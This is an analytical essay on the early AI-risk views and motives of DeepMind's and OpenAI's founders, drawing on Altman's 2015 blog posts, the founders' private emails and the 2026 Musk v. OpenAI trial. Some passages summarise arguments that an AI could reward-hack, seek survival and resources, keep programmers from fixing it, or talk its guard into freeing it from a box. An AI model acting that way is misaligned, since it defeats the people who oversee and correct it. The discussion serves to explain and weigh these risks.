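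The military condition did not last either. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the blog post that accompanied the change. Google has since made an agreement with the US Department of War. Alex Turner, who tried to prevent the agreement and resigned, said it lets the department use Google's models for essentially anything the government wants, including autonomous weapons, according to the LessWrong post *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. The post called this a cautionary tale, because Hassabis had sold DeepMind on the condition that nothing like it would happen. Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026) described the dispute inside DeepMind over defence contracts as "bruising".

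### Whether the demand was for show

A cynic could say that the founders never meant the board to work, and that they got credit for asking for it and then let it lapse. A more sympathetic explanation is that they were sincere but had sold the company to Google, the only party that could break the promise. The board was likely to fail in either case, so its failure doesn't help much in choosing between these explanations. The founders' actions before and after it failed are better evidence.

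The founders' treatment of other overseers counts against them. Suleyman, who had pushed hardest to bind Google, seems to have been reluctant to accept limits himself. In 2016 DeepMind set up a health division under him, with an Independent Review Panel of well-known figures from British health care and technology. One of them, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than real oversight, according to several people who spoke to Hodson. Suleyman had scoffed when Bracken asked whether members could have the powers of non-executive directors. DeepMind's spokesperson had "no recollection" of this, and the panel's head, Julian Huppert, argued that its members' freedom to speak openly made it more radical than Bracken allowed.

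Hassabis and Legg did not resign in protest either when the talks failed in 2021. Turner's resignation is stronger evidence of his beliefs than their decision to stay is of theirs. But a sincere founder might also have stayed if he thought AGI was coming anyway and that he would have more influence over it inside Google than outside. Staying was also comfortable, so it is weak evidence for or against their sincerity.

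The founders' private behavior is harder to explain if they wanted only a good reputation. They reportedly turned down more money to get the board, and they did not announce it when they won it, though a leak made it public almost at once. When the board failed, they spent years seeking a stronger arrangement. They would have had little reason to do that if they had wanted a safeguard only for show, since they could already mention the secret board in interviews.

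The demand was therefore probably sincere, but it shows less about the founders than their defenders sometimes suggest. They believed that AGI was possible and that it would be dangerous for Google alone to decide how to use it. They may also have believed that AGI could escape everyone's control, as Legg had written before the sale, but they could have asked for the board without believing that.

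Their experience also gave them an honest reason to want regulation later. A founder who has learned that a private contract can't restrain his own employer may reasonably conclude that only a government can. Hassabis has since called for a standards body within the US government to oversee the companies that build the most advanced models. Such a body would bind Google without depending on its goodwill, but it would also bind Google's competitors, so a founder with no fear of AI might still want it.

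## Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts on superhuman machine intelligence

In 2015, a year after Google bought DeepMind, Sam Altman argued in two posts on his personal blog that machines might kill everyone. The posts have become the most quoted of the founders' early warnings. Altman was then president of Y Combinator, which he had joined as a part-time partner in 2011. According to his biography on the website of INET, an economics institute, he studied computer science at Stanford University and worked in its AI laboratory.

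Altman published part 1 on 25 February 2015 and told readers that part 2 would follow the next day, but it came out later. On the day it appeared, VentureBeat quoted part 1 as a post from "last week", and on Friday 6 March Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) said part 2 had appeared that week, so part 2 dates from the first six days of March. About three months after part 1, Altman emailed Musk about starting an AI laboratory. OpenAI incorporated about nine months after part 2.

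### Why Altman thought machines might kill everyone

Altman had planned to write only about regulation. He added *Machine intelligence, part 1* because reactions to his drafts convinced him that he first had to explain why anyone should be afraid. He called superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He ranked it above other dangers but did not say how likely it was. He thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period and a high death rate, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone.

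Altman's argument starts from the fact that most machine intelligence programs have a "fitness function", a measure of success that the program tries to increase. He had learned at Stanford that programs often score well in ways nobody predicted, which researchers call reward hacking when the result is unwanted. Somebody might one day give a program the goal of surviving and reproducing. Even without that goal, Altman argued, as Bostrom had, a program could seek survival and resources because they help with almost any goal.

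Altman compared the danger to washing our hands, which we do because bacteria get in the way of our plans, not because we wish them ill.

Altman recommended *Superintelligence* in the post as the best thing he had seen on the subject. His first-hand observation from Stanford supports only part of the argument that AI could cause extinction. When a program scores well in some unexpected way, the result is usually useless or silly, and the programmers notice and fix it. A program that threatened humanity would also have to stop them from fixing it. Altman answered that machines might overtake people too quickly for anyone to react.

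Altman described progress in machine intelligence as a "double exponential function". People were improving programs and computers at an exponential rate, he wrote, and self-improving software would also improve exponentially. Progress might look slow and then suddenly "go vertical".

Altman used "double exponential" loosely. If two things each double every year and their effects multiply, the result quadruples every year, which is ordinary exponential growth. Starting from 2, it would reach 512 after four years. In a double exponential, the growth rate itself rises exponentially. A quantity that starts at 2 and squares itself every year reaches 65,536 in the same time. Software would improve like that only if each improvement made the next one much larger or quicker, and Legg had warned in 2011 that diminishing returns might prevent this. Altman also wrote that progress might be so gradual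 that people barely noticed it, so he was describing a hard takeoff as a possibility, not predicting one.

Altman thought it was hard to have a strong opinion on whether SMI was ten years away or a hundred. "We could be completely off track, or we could be one algorithm away", he wrote. He argued that people underestimate progress because whenever a machine masters something, such as chess, they decide that it never required much intelligence. He conceded that researchers had made little progress in forty years on the parts that seemed really hard, such as learning and creativity, but he thought those abilities might emerge from a few algorithms running on a lot of computing power. He pointed out that human brains can do far more than chimpanzee brains, even though the two don't look very different.

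Altman ended by criticising people who agreed that SMI would be dangerous but were sure that it was very far off or would never come, which he called "sloppy, dangerous thinking". He returned to the point in *Technology predictions*, his next post after part 2, which listed experts who had wrongly dismissed space travel, nuclear energy and other inventions. He credited the last entry, that SMI was "prima facie ridiculous", to "many otherwise smart people, 2015". The list is weak evidence because it leaves out experts who correctly dismissed bad ideas.

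The argument about dates is still the best part of the post. Altman only had to show that nobody could be confident SMI was far away, not that it was near. His guess about a few algorithms and a lot of computing power has also held up well, because much of the progress since 2015 has come from running a few general methods on far more powerful hardware. But uncertainty about the date does not settle how much to do now. Researchers who start too early may prepare for the wrong kind of machine, as Amodei warned Tallinn on the phone in 2011.

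One of Altman's four favourite explanations for why we see no sign of aliens was that biological life always ends up building machines that destroy it. It was less convincing because we should be able to see the machines too. To account for that, he had to assume that they hide "for some reason".

Altman was also oddly calm about human extinction. If a fitter species replaced humans, he wrote, that would in some sense be "the system working as designed", though as a human he felt we should fight it.

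### What he wanted governments to do

In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked the US government and all other governments to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence. He thought a great deal would depend on who built the first one, so regulation would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", though he did not explain how a regulator would tell them apart.

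Altman's proposed rules would cover people who misused machine intelligence, for example to wreck financial markets or air traffic control, as well as accidents in which a superhuman machine intelligence behaved unpredictably. He wanted a new agency because the US government had "broken all trust with the tech community". Dataconomy took this to refer to the accusations against American intelligence agencies. His precedent for controlling private knowledge that could cause mass death was SILEX, a laser uranium-enrichment method that a private company had developed and the government had classified.

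Altman made five proposals and admitted they were not nearly specific enough. The agency would first have to observe progress, partly by looking worldwide for groups that were training a significant machine intelligence or seemed to be getting help from one. Companies working on SMI would also periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without revealing how they did it.

This could work if building SMI required a large, well-funded group, which Altman thought most likely. But inspectors would have trouble finding a smaller group, and shortly before part 1, Altman had written in a post about the software revolution that a few hundred people in an office with nothing but laptops might be able to develop an AI that could end human life.

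Altman next proposed requiring safeguards during development. Beyond a certain point, developers might have to work only on computers not connected to a network, get a person's approval for each round of self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of their code. He thought these safeguards were worth trying but was "not very optimistic" that they would stop anything except accidental errors. He thought humans would always be the weak link, and he mentioned the AI-in-a-box thought experiments, in which a confined machine talks its guard into letting it out. The safeguards might therefore catch a bug, but they would do much less against the machine he had described in part 1, which protects itself because survival helps it reach its goal.

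He then proposed three operating rules for the first SMI:

- It must cause no harm to humanity, directly or indirectly.
- It should detect any other SMI under development but do nothing about it.
- Apart from that detection, it must have no effect on the world.

Altman acknowledged that nobody knew how to build a machine that would follow these rules. Such a machine would be almost useless, because it could not cure a disease or even answer a question without affecting the world. It would earn its owner nothing, so the rules are a strange proposal from anyone hoping to get rich from SMI. They would also let an SMI watch its rivals but not stop them, which conflicts with his earlier post about software, where he hoped a good AI might stop a bad one.

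The fourth proposal was to give plenty of research money to groups that complied with the rules, especially those working on safety. Of the proposals, this one comes closest to serving Altman's own interests. By June he had invested in a company that he said was doing safety research, and by the end of the year he had co-founded a laboratory that might have qualified for the money.

Finally, Altman wanted a longer-term framework for living safely and happily alongside SMI. He thought the most optimistic version was some kind of human-machine merger, but that nobody had to work it out yet. SMI might solve many of humanity's problems or let people upload their minds to computers and live forever, but he thought the good outcome was "not the default case".

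Altman, himself an investor, expected the law to work mainly by cutting off funding for illegal research, since most venture capital firms and large technology companies do not want to break major laws. One reader objected that regulation would give an advantage to people who were willing to get around it. Altman had addressed only the related worry that strict American rules would let another country build SMI first, arguing that a little regulation would not cancel out the "huge head start" of US companies.

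Altman thought superhuman machine intelligence was "probably still decades away". In a footnote, he suggested how readers could estimate the date themselves. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and the average cell fires five times a second, which makes 500 trillion signals a second. If a computer needed only one calculation to imitate each signal, it would have to run at half a petaflop, a speed the fastest supercomputer had passed by 2008. On this very crude count, the hardware already existed and researchers lacked only the right algorithms, a situation Legg had also expected.

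### The people who read his drafts

At the end of part 2, Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts of both posts, and singled out "Dario Amodei (especially Dario)". Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, and Luke Muehlhauser, who was running MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), were also among the few people then discussing AI risk seriously. The rest were mostly from the start-up world, including Patrick Collison, a founder of Stripe, and Paul Buchheit, the creator of Gmail and a partner at Y Combinator.

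These people had known one another's arguments for years. GiveWell's staff spoke to members of the Singularity Institute in February 2011, according to notes published by Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell. Amodei and Karnofsky took part in the call with Tallinn that May. Karnofsky later married Amodei's sister Daniela, according to *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*.

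Because of these ties, Altman's posts and Amodei's later warnings are not independent evidence that founders feared AI. But the posts do show that Amodei was spending time on an argument about human extinction early in 2015, before he had published any safety research and before OpenAI existed. They do not show how much of the argument he agreed with. He had been sceptical of the Singularity Institute's ideas in 2011, and Altman may have been thanking him for criticism.

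Karnofsky had been sceptical in 2011 as well. Altman gave his drafts to him and Amodei, who were likely to find flaws in the argument, which suggests that he cared whether it was right. People who distrust Altman suspect that he claimed to share this community's concerns only because he saw it as a possible source of opposition. Thanking its members by name would also have helped to win them over, so the acknowledgements do not show which explanation is correct. According to *Gods and Demons*, by the time Amodei left OpenAI, he and his fellow founders of Anthropic disagreed fundamentally with Altman about how seriously to take the danger.

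### What Altman owned in 2015

When Altman wrote the posts, he had no AI company of his own, but he made his living by investing in start-ups, at Y Combinator and through Hydrazine Capital, a firm he had founded. He may therefore have had a commercial stake in AI, though people who quote the posts as an early warning usually assume he didn't.

Altman probably owned a small part of Vicarious, a company that was trying to build AGI. StartupIntros' *Series B funding round for Vicarious raising $40M in March 2014* lists him among the individual investors, along with Musk, Thiel and Jeff Bezos. Zuckerberg led the round. In January 2015, weeks before Altman's posts, *In development* (Mangalindan, 2015) compared what Vicarious hoped to build to the talking software in the film *Her*, which thinks and learns much like a person. Vicarious co-founder Scott Phoenix expected the company's greatest long-run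 value to come from AGI, according to *Vicarious Is The AI Company That Includes Zuckerberg, Bezos, Musk, And Thiel* (High, 2016).

StartupIntros, a commercial database, is a weak source, and its listing omits the amount Altman invested. If the listing is right, the premise that he had no stake is strictly false. But it is unclear whether the posts made his stake more valuable. Investors might have paid more for shares in Vicarious if they believed his claim that SMI was possible, and less if they expected governments to adopt the rules he proposed.

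In early June 2015, Altman disclosed his other known AI investment at a conference held by Airbnb, telling the audience he had recently invested in a company doing "AI safety research". *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm* (Weinberger, 2015) reported the remark but did not name the company. Altman also said that if he were President Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety. An AI safety company has more to gain from public fear and such spending than almost any other business. But someone who was afraid of AI might well invest in one, and someone trying to hide a conflict of interest probably wouldn't mention it on stage.

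Altman told the same audience that an investor could have a real interest in a technology that was decades away. Weinberger quoted him as saying that Y Combinator invested with a "kind of infinite time horizon". It had four or five investments in nuclear power and could wait two or three decades for them to pay off.

Altman's views on regulation in general are better evidence that he was sincere. Some weeks before the two posts, he published a list of ways to make the American economy grow faster. One was to reduce regulation, and he complained that four companies he worked with had at least partly left the country in 2014, three of them because of regulators. In the same passage, he said he would like to see "a lot more" regulation of AI development. He would have had no reason to make that exception if he had been thinking only of his companies.

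But the exception would have required hardly any company in Y Combinator's portfolio to change what it was doing. Altman wanted rules that caused "minimal drag on innovation", and in part 2 he described the necessary safety research as almost entirely separate from ordinary work on AI. The exemption he asked for in 2023 would likewise have spared most AI companies.

In his list of economic reforms, Altman also suggested that regulators might make better decisions if their pay included some form of equity in what they regulated. This looks worse in hindsight, because regulators paid that way would have had a financial reason to let AI companies go ahead. He was complaining about slow approvals for drugs and other products at the time and probably did not have SMI in mind.

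### From regulating SMI to building it

Neither post says that Altman should build SMI himself, but by autumn he was preparing to. On 7 October, in *YC Research*, Altman (2015) announced a non-profit laboratory for work that did not suit start-ups, including technology that Y Combinator said "shouldn't be owned by any one company". The laboratory would have a process for handling research that could be dangerous. Altman expected to announce its first group in a month or two. The timing suggests that this group was OpenAI, which launched that December.

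Karen Hao is cynical about the idealism behind OpenAI. She told Democracy Now! that Google already employed much of the best AI talent, and that Altman couldn't compete with it on money or by being first. In her account, he needed another way to attract researchers and win public goodwill, so he gave OpenAI a mission.

That may well explain some of what he said once he was recruiting, but it explains the blog posts less well. He would have had to be planning a laboratory by February 2015, and there is no good evidence that he was. If he had been, he would also have been unlikely to propose that the first SMI should have no effect on the world. However, he had already written that good people needed a stronger technological edge than bad ones, and that belief could easily have led him to decide to build the technology himself.

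After YC Research began, Altman gave a talk about AI to TheFamily, a start-up organisation in France. Dror, in *TheFamily*, quoted him as saying that no single group or company should control the technology, partly because "it's super dangerous". He also said that humans were in some sense "the boot-loader for digital life". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. These remarks show that his opinion had not changed since February, but they are weaker evidence that he believed it, because by then he was citing the danger as a reason for people to support a laboratory he was involved in.

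### The joke about the end of the world

Altman made his most famous remark of 2015 at the Airbnb conference, where Mike Curtis, the company's vice president of engineering, interviewed him on stage. When they discussed the growing market for AI, Altman said, according to Weinberger, that AI would "probably most likely" bring about the end of the world, but that some great companies would come along before then.

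Tom's Guide gives a slightly longer version of the remark, in which AI would "sort of" lead to the end of the world and the great companies would use "serious machine learning". It read the remark as admitting that powerful technology brings both benefits and responsibility. Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, thought Altman was at least partly joking. TechRadar was still using the remark as a quote of the day in June 2026 (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, in *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman*).

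Shin is probably right. Taken literally, Altman's remark meant that AI was more likely than not to end the world, which goes well beyond anything in his posts. People joke about things they fear and about things they find absurd, so it is poor evidence of what he believed. It does suggest that the danger had not put him off investing in AI.

Within a few minutes of that remark, he explained why people would rather live near a coal plant than a nuclear one, although the coal plant is more dangerous. He said people are more sensitive to "theatrical extreme risk" than to "boring, slow, plodding risk". Critics of his blog posts could have made the same point against him, since Ng and others thought that talk of killer machines distracted people from duller problems such as lost jobs. There is no sign that anyone raised this objection with Altman, but he could have answered that a nuclear accident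 leaves most of humanity alive to learn from it.

### How people reacted

The press treated the posts as part of a trend. VentureBeat summarised Altman's proposals without much comment and connected them to recent remarks by Musk and Bill Gates. Dataconomy described him in a headline as jumping on a bandwagon. Altman took a smaller risk than Legg had in 2008, because the subject was already in the news after the Future of Life Institute's conference on AI in Puerto Rico that January, which Altman had not attended. Bostrom's book had also been a bestseller, as The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) later noted.

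The posts caused a good deal of argument, and some readers found them hard to accept. Altman's jibe about "otherwise smart people" suggests that he had met with some ridicule. Other readers were impressed. Part 2 has 844 upvotes on his blog, which does not count dislikes, and one reader thought his proposed safeguards sounded sensible.

The warmest response came from people who were already worried about AI risk. On 6 June the Future of Life Institute published a short post about the Airbnb interview, *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015). Galef calculated that $100 billion would be about 10,000 times as much as the institute's own grant programme, and joked that it might be time to run advertisements for Altman as president.

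There is no sign that the posts harmed Altman. He kept his job, and rules about superhuman machine intelligence, which did not yet exist, posed little threat to the start-ups he depended on. The posts gave him credibility with the community concerned about AI risk, which probably helped him at OpenAI, where Musk and later Amodei joined him. He may not have expected this benefit in February, when he had no laboratory to staff. But he must have known that this community, which included rich donors and capable researchers, would read the posts, because he had asked some of its leading members to check his drafts.

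## The private emails behind the founding of OpenAI

Less than three months after finishing his blog posts, Altman began emailing Musk about whether they should build advanced AI themselves. The founders wrote these emails in private, so they had less reason than a blogger to worry about how they looked, but they were still trying to persuade one another. Altman wanted Musk's money and reputation, and later Brockman and Sutskever wanted to keep Musk involved without giving him control.

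A founder's statement to Musk that he feared AI is weak evidence that the founder was afraid, because Musk already feared AI and had money to give. Remarks that Musk would not have liked, or that both people took for granted, are better evidence.

### How the emails came out

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and OpenAI (2024) responded that March by publishing some of the founders' emails on its website. It published another batch in December, and more appeared in court filings. Many others came out at the trial, which began in Oakland, California, in April 2026.

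On 18 May a nine-person jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to Michigan Public (2026). The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict that day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the time limit was three years and that the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to DW.

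The verdict therefore doesn't show what the founders believed. The trial is still useful because it put their messages on record, and each side had lawyers ready to catch the other's mistakes.

Both sides also chose messages that helped them. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* reprinted Brockman's private notes from November 2017 and marked in blue the words Musk had quoted in court. Brockman had written that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a public mission. OpenAI commented that they would have stayed with the non-profit if it could have raised enough money. The founders also settled many things by phone and in person, and the emails refer to several conversations that nobody seems to have recorded.

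### Someone other than Google

Altman sent the first email on 25 May 2015, with the subject line "question". He wrote that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

Sam Altman asked Elon Musk whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", according to the court document reprinted in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Altman thought he could recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers. The technology would belong to the world through some kind of non-profit, but the researchers would get start-up-style pay if the project worked. He said they would obviously comply with all regulation and "aggressively support" it. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably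 worth a conversation".

Altman's email to Musk asked whether AI could be stopped, a question that someone who thought of AI only as a business would have had little reason to ask. But Musk was rich and already feared both AI and Google's control of it, so the question was also very likely to interest him. The email is better evidence when read with Altman's blog posts, because he expressed the same fear there before he was asking Musk for anything.

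Altman's plan had the same weakness as Tallinn's investment in DeepMind, because a careful new laboratory can make its rivals hurry. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if Google builds AGI first and 10% if a more careful group does. A careful group with an even chance of winning would reduce the overall risk from 20% to 15%. But if the race makes both groups less careful and raises each one's risk by half, to 30% and 15%, the overall risk is 22.5%, which is higher than if the new laboratory had never been founded. Altman did not mention this possibility in the email, nor did he suggest spending the money on regulation or safety research alone, both of which he had recommended in March.

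### The letter on regulation

On 24 June Altman sent Musk a longer plan, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. The laboratory would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". He thought this was the safest future because it would spread power widely. He added that safety should be "a first-class requirement", but did not say what that would involve in practice.

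The plan was meant to keep AI from concentrating power, but Altman suggested that five rich men govern the project: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and when it wasn't obvious what that meant, "the 5 of us would decide".

Altman then turned to "the regulation letter", which he and Musk had evidently discussed before. He thought they should wait until the laboratory got going. He could then release the letter with a message saying that, now that they were starting the laboratory, he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed for safety. He was happy to leave Musk's name off and suspected that more people would support the letter once it was out. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

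Altman may have thought that governments would listen more closely to someone who was building AI than to an investor who wrote a blog. He had already published his proposals for regulation, so he wasn't hiding his opinion. But the delay suited the laboratory, because it could hire its first staff before a campaign for new rules began, and the letter would present its founder as someone asking for limits on his own work.

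The email shows that, eight years before he asked the Senate for licences, Altman was thinking about how a call for regulation would fit with launching an AI laboratory. It does not show that he was insincere about regulation, since people often choose when to publicise views they hold. The later emails that have been made public do not seem to mention the letter.

### A second key for dangerous releases

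By October Altman was discussing large donations with Musk. According to Field's list of trial exhibits for *The Verge*, Altman proposed that he and Musk become the first members of a Safety Board, with three more people possibly joining over the following year. He called the board a "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous.

The phrase suggests the system for launching nuclear missiles, in which two people must turn separate keys so that neither can act alone. That safeguard works only if different people hold the keys, but Altman and Musk were also planning to govern the laboratory. Until others joined the board, they could have approved a dangerous release themselves.

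Musk answered that governance was "critical" and that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. On 20 November Altman sent him a more definite plan, which OpenAI later published. Altman, Musk and Sutskever would sit on the board of a non-profit called YC AI and choose two outsiders by majority vote. Its bylaws would bar anyone from releasing technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity" without the board's consent, and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule.

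A founder who cared only about speed would have had no reason to propose such a rule, except perhaps to reassure Musk and get his money. Musk did not comment on the rule in his reply. He objected that the laboratory sounded like a subsidiary of Y Combinator and suggested an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it.

The rule would also have applied only to releases. The board could have stopped staff from publishing a program that criminals could misuse, but it could have done little about a machine that escaped control while researchers were testing it, which is closer to what Altman had described in February. This email did not include the safeguards he had proposed against that danger in March.

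### Recruiting people to a mission

Brockman was doing much of the hiring. On 22 November he told Musk that he wanted the laboratory to be a neutral group that would make the discussion about "humanity winning" rather than about any one company. In the next sentence he called this the best way to become a leading research institution. He seems to have thought the idealism was both right and useful.

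Musk thought there was "a lot of value to having the public root for us to succeed". He also thought the planned $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He told Brockman to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not provide. OpenAI later said the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

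On 8 December Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of the opening paragraphs of the launch announcement. Both wrote about preventing AI's power from becoming too concentrated, and neither mentioned extinction or machines escaping control. This counts against the idea that they used fear of AI to sell the laboratory. They were trying to attract the best researchers, many of whom would have found talk of extinction silly.

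Some of the researchers gave up more, relative to their wealth, than the men who recruited them. In February 2016 Brockman told Musk that members of the founding team earned $275,000 a year plus 0.25% of Y Combinator's stock. One of them, Wojciech Zaremba, had received a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory. His refusal is good evidence that he cared about something other than money, but that may have been his colleagues or the freedom to publish rather than any fear of AI.

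### Hassabis's warning about open source

On 2 January 2016 Hassabis emailed Musk to congratulate him on landing a Falcon 9 rocket. Earlier copies of the email had Hassabis's name blacked out, but the version from the trial record in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) shows it.

After the congratulations, Hassabis wrote that he had seen Musk, Altman and others from OpenAI praising open-source AI in many interviews. He presumed Musk realised that this was not a "panacea that will somehow magically solve the safety problem". He wrote that there were many good arguments that the approach was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, "Should AI Be Open?", and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

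Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues, and Sutskever replied within an hour that the essay was about a hard takeoff, in which AI improves very suddenly. He said that if this happened, and a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware build an unsafe AI, which would go through the hard takeoff.

Sutskever did not dispute the argument and wrote that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

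Hassabis had competitive reasons to object, since OpenAI had been hiring in his field for weeks and its promise to publish helped it attract researchers. But he was writing privately to Musk, who could easily have replied that the danger was imaginary. He also referred to "the safety problem" as something they both already accepted, which is better evidence of his concern than an attempt to convince Musk that the problem existed.

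Sutskever's reply is evidence that OpenAI's founders took catastrophic risk seriously in private, since he restated the argument accurately and changed his long-term plan to fit it. It is also evidence that recruitment was an undisclosed motive for their public enthusiasm for openness. OpenAI quoted the email in the main text of its March 2024 post to show that Musk had never expected the company to give everything away, but it ended the quotation just before the words about recruitment.

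The founders were willing to disclose some of their doubts about openness. In March 2016 Brockman sent Musk answers he planned to give a fact-checker at *Wired*. In one, he wrote that giving away research was best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. In another, which was closer to the counter-argument Hassabis had asked for, he wrote that many AI agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check. That could work if AI improved gradually, but not in a hard takeoff, where one agent would quickly leave the others behind.

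### The fear of an AGI dictatorship

By July 2017 Sutskever believed that AGI could be close. He told Musk that in as little as four years, experiments might be so large that researchers could start one in the evening and wake up to AGI, if they had the right algorithm. He expected finding the algorithm to take another two to four years, and he thought the hardware would cost less than $10 billion. Eighteen months earlier, he had worried about an unscrupulous person with overwhelming hardware. Now he wanted OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", partly to catch up with Google.

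The founders then spent several weeks negotiating over a for-profit company. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" and that they shared Musk's concern that Hassabis could create one. They told Musk it was therefore a bad idea to set up a company in which he could become a dictator if he chose to.

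They also criticised themselves for letting the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They had not pressed Musk about control because they thought their equity was good enough. They compared this attitude to that of AI experts who dismiss safety because they do not really believe they will build AGI.

They wrote to Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement because they did not understand his "cost function", meaning what he was trying to minimise. They could not see why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

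Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. The next morning Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. According to Shivon Zilis, Musk's link to OpenAI, Altman also said he needed ten days away to figure out how much he could trust Brockman and Sutskever.

This email is much better evidence than the ones that flattered Musk. The senders knew they could lose their main donor over it. Musk had already held back one of his regular $5 million donations in August, according to Field. They also confessed to being tempted by money, which people rarely invent. They did stand to gain from limiting Musk's control, since that would have left more for them, but in the same email they offered to give up their equity.

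However, Sutskever and Brockman's greatest fear in this email was that one man would control AGI. That is a different danger from an AGI that nobody controls, though a permanent dictatorship could be a comparable catastrophe. At the trial, Altman testified that the co-founders felt no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). The 2017 email supports that testimony, although Sutskever and Brockman were also unsure about Altman's motives.

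### Musk's warnings and his bids for control

Musk warned the public about AI before Altman did. In August 2014 he tweeted that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that it was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and compared developing it to "summoning the demon". He had no AI lab to promote at the time, but he ran a carmaker that would soon depend on AI for self-driving.

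Musk traced OpenAI's origins to his birthday-party quarrel with Larry Page. According to Metz and colleagues, Page described a future in which people merged with machines and many kinds of intelligence competed for resources, with the best one winning. Musk said the machines would then destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. Musk later called the insult "the last straw" and told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that OpenAI existed because Page did not take safety seriously enough.

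Musk gave another reason for his break with Page under oath. In a September 2025 deposition, he connected it to his recruitment of Sutskever from Google, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*. This account and the more flattering one Musk tells in interviews could both be true. Musk may have decided to start a rival because of what Page said about humanity, and Page may have ended the friendship because Musk took one of his best scientists.

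Musk's private messages are consistent with his public fears. In November 2015, when he was deciding how much time to give the new laboratory, he wrote to Altman that if he really believed AI was potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief". In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if the company won. He was still worried in December 2018, ten months after leaving OpenAI's board, when he wrote that humanity's future was "in the hands of Demis", according to Internal Tech Emails.

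Musk wanted a good deal of power, though. In September 2017 he asked for the right to appoint four directors and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 people. Zilis reported that Musk was fairly firm about owning 50% to 60% of the shares. OpenAI says he told the others that he did not care about equity personally but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. Altman testified that Musk also wanted control of OpenAI to pass to his children when he died, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

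At the trial, Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission. OpenAI's lawyers suggested that he had become more concerned about safety when other people were in charge. The company also argued that the lawsuit was mainly meant to undermine a competitor of xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

The emails give the lawyers' suggestion some support. In 2017 Musk had no safety objection to one person controlling an AGI company if he was that person. His efforts to hire OpenAI's staff are also hard to reconcile with his belief that the world needed a counterweight to Google. In June 2017 he hired the researcher Andrej Karpathy away from OpenAI to work on Tesla's self-driving software. In February 2018, as he was leaving the board, he told Zilis that he would try to move three or four more people to Tesla.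 OpenAI's lawyers argued that his hiring for a rival business gave him "unclean hands", which could have counted against his claim, but the jury never had to consider that defence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

Musk would answer that OpenAI was going to fail anyway. In November 2018 he told the game developer Gabe Newell that he had lost confidence that it could raise enough money. He thought Tesla, with billions of dollars a year in cash flow, had at least a "dark horse chance to keep Google honest". Someone truly afraid of Google might well have reasoned this way. Musk would also have been much better placed to profit from success at Tesla, since he owned a large part of it and none of OpenAI.

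The lawyers' suggestion is less convincing as a complete explanation, because Musk received no equity for his donations and warned about AI both before he had a laboratory and while he was paying for one. He probably did fear AI, especially in the hands of people he could not overrule. That fear would be sincere but also convenient for him, and it would lead him to call for limits on his competitors more readily than on himself.

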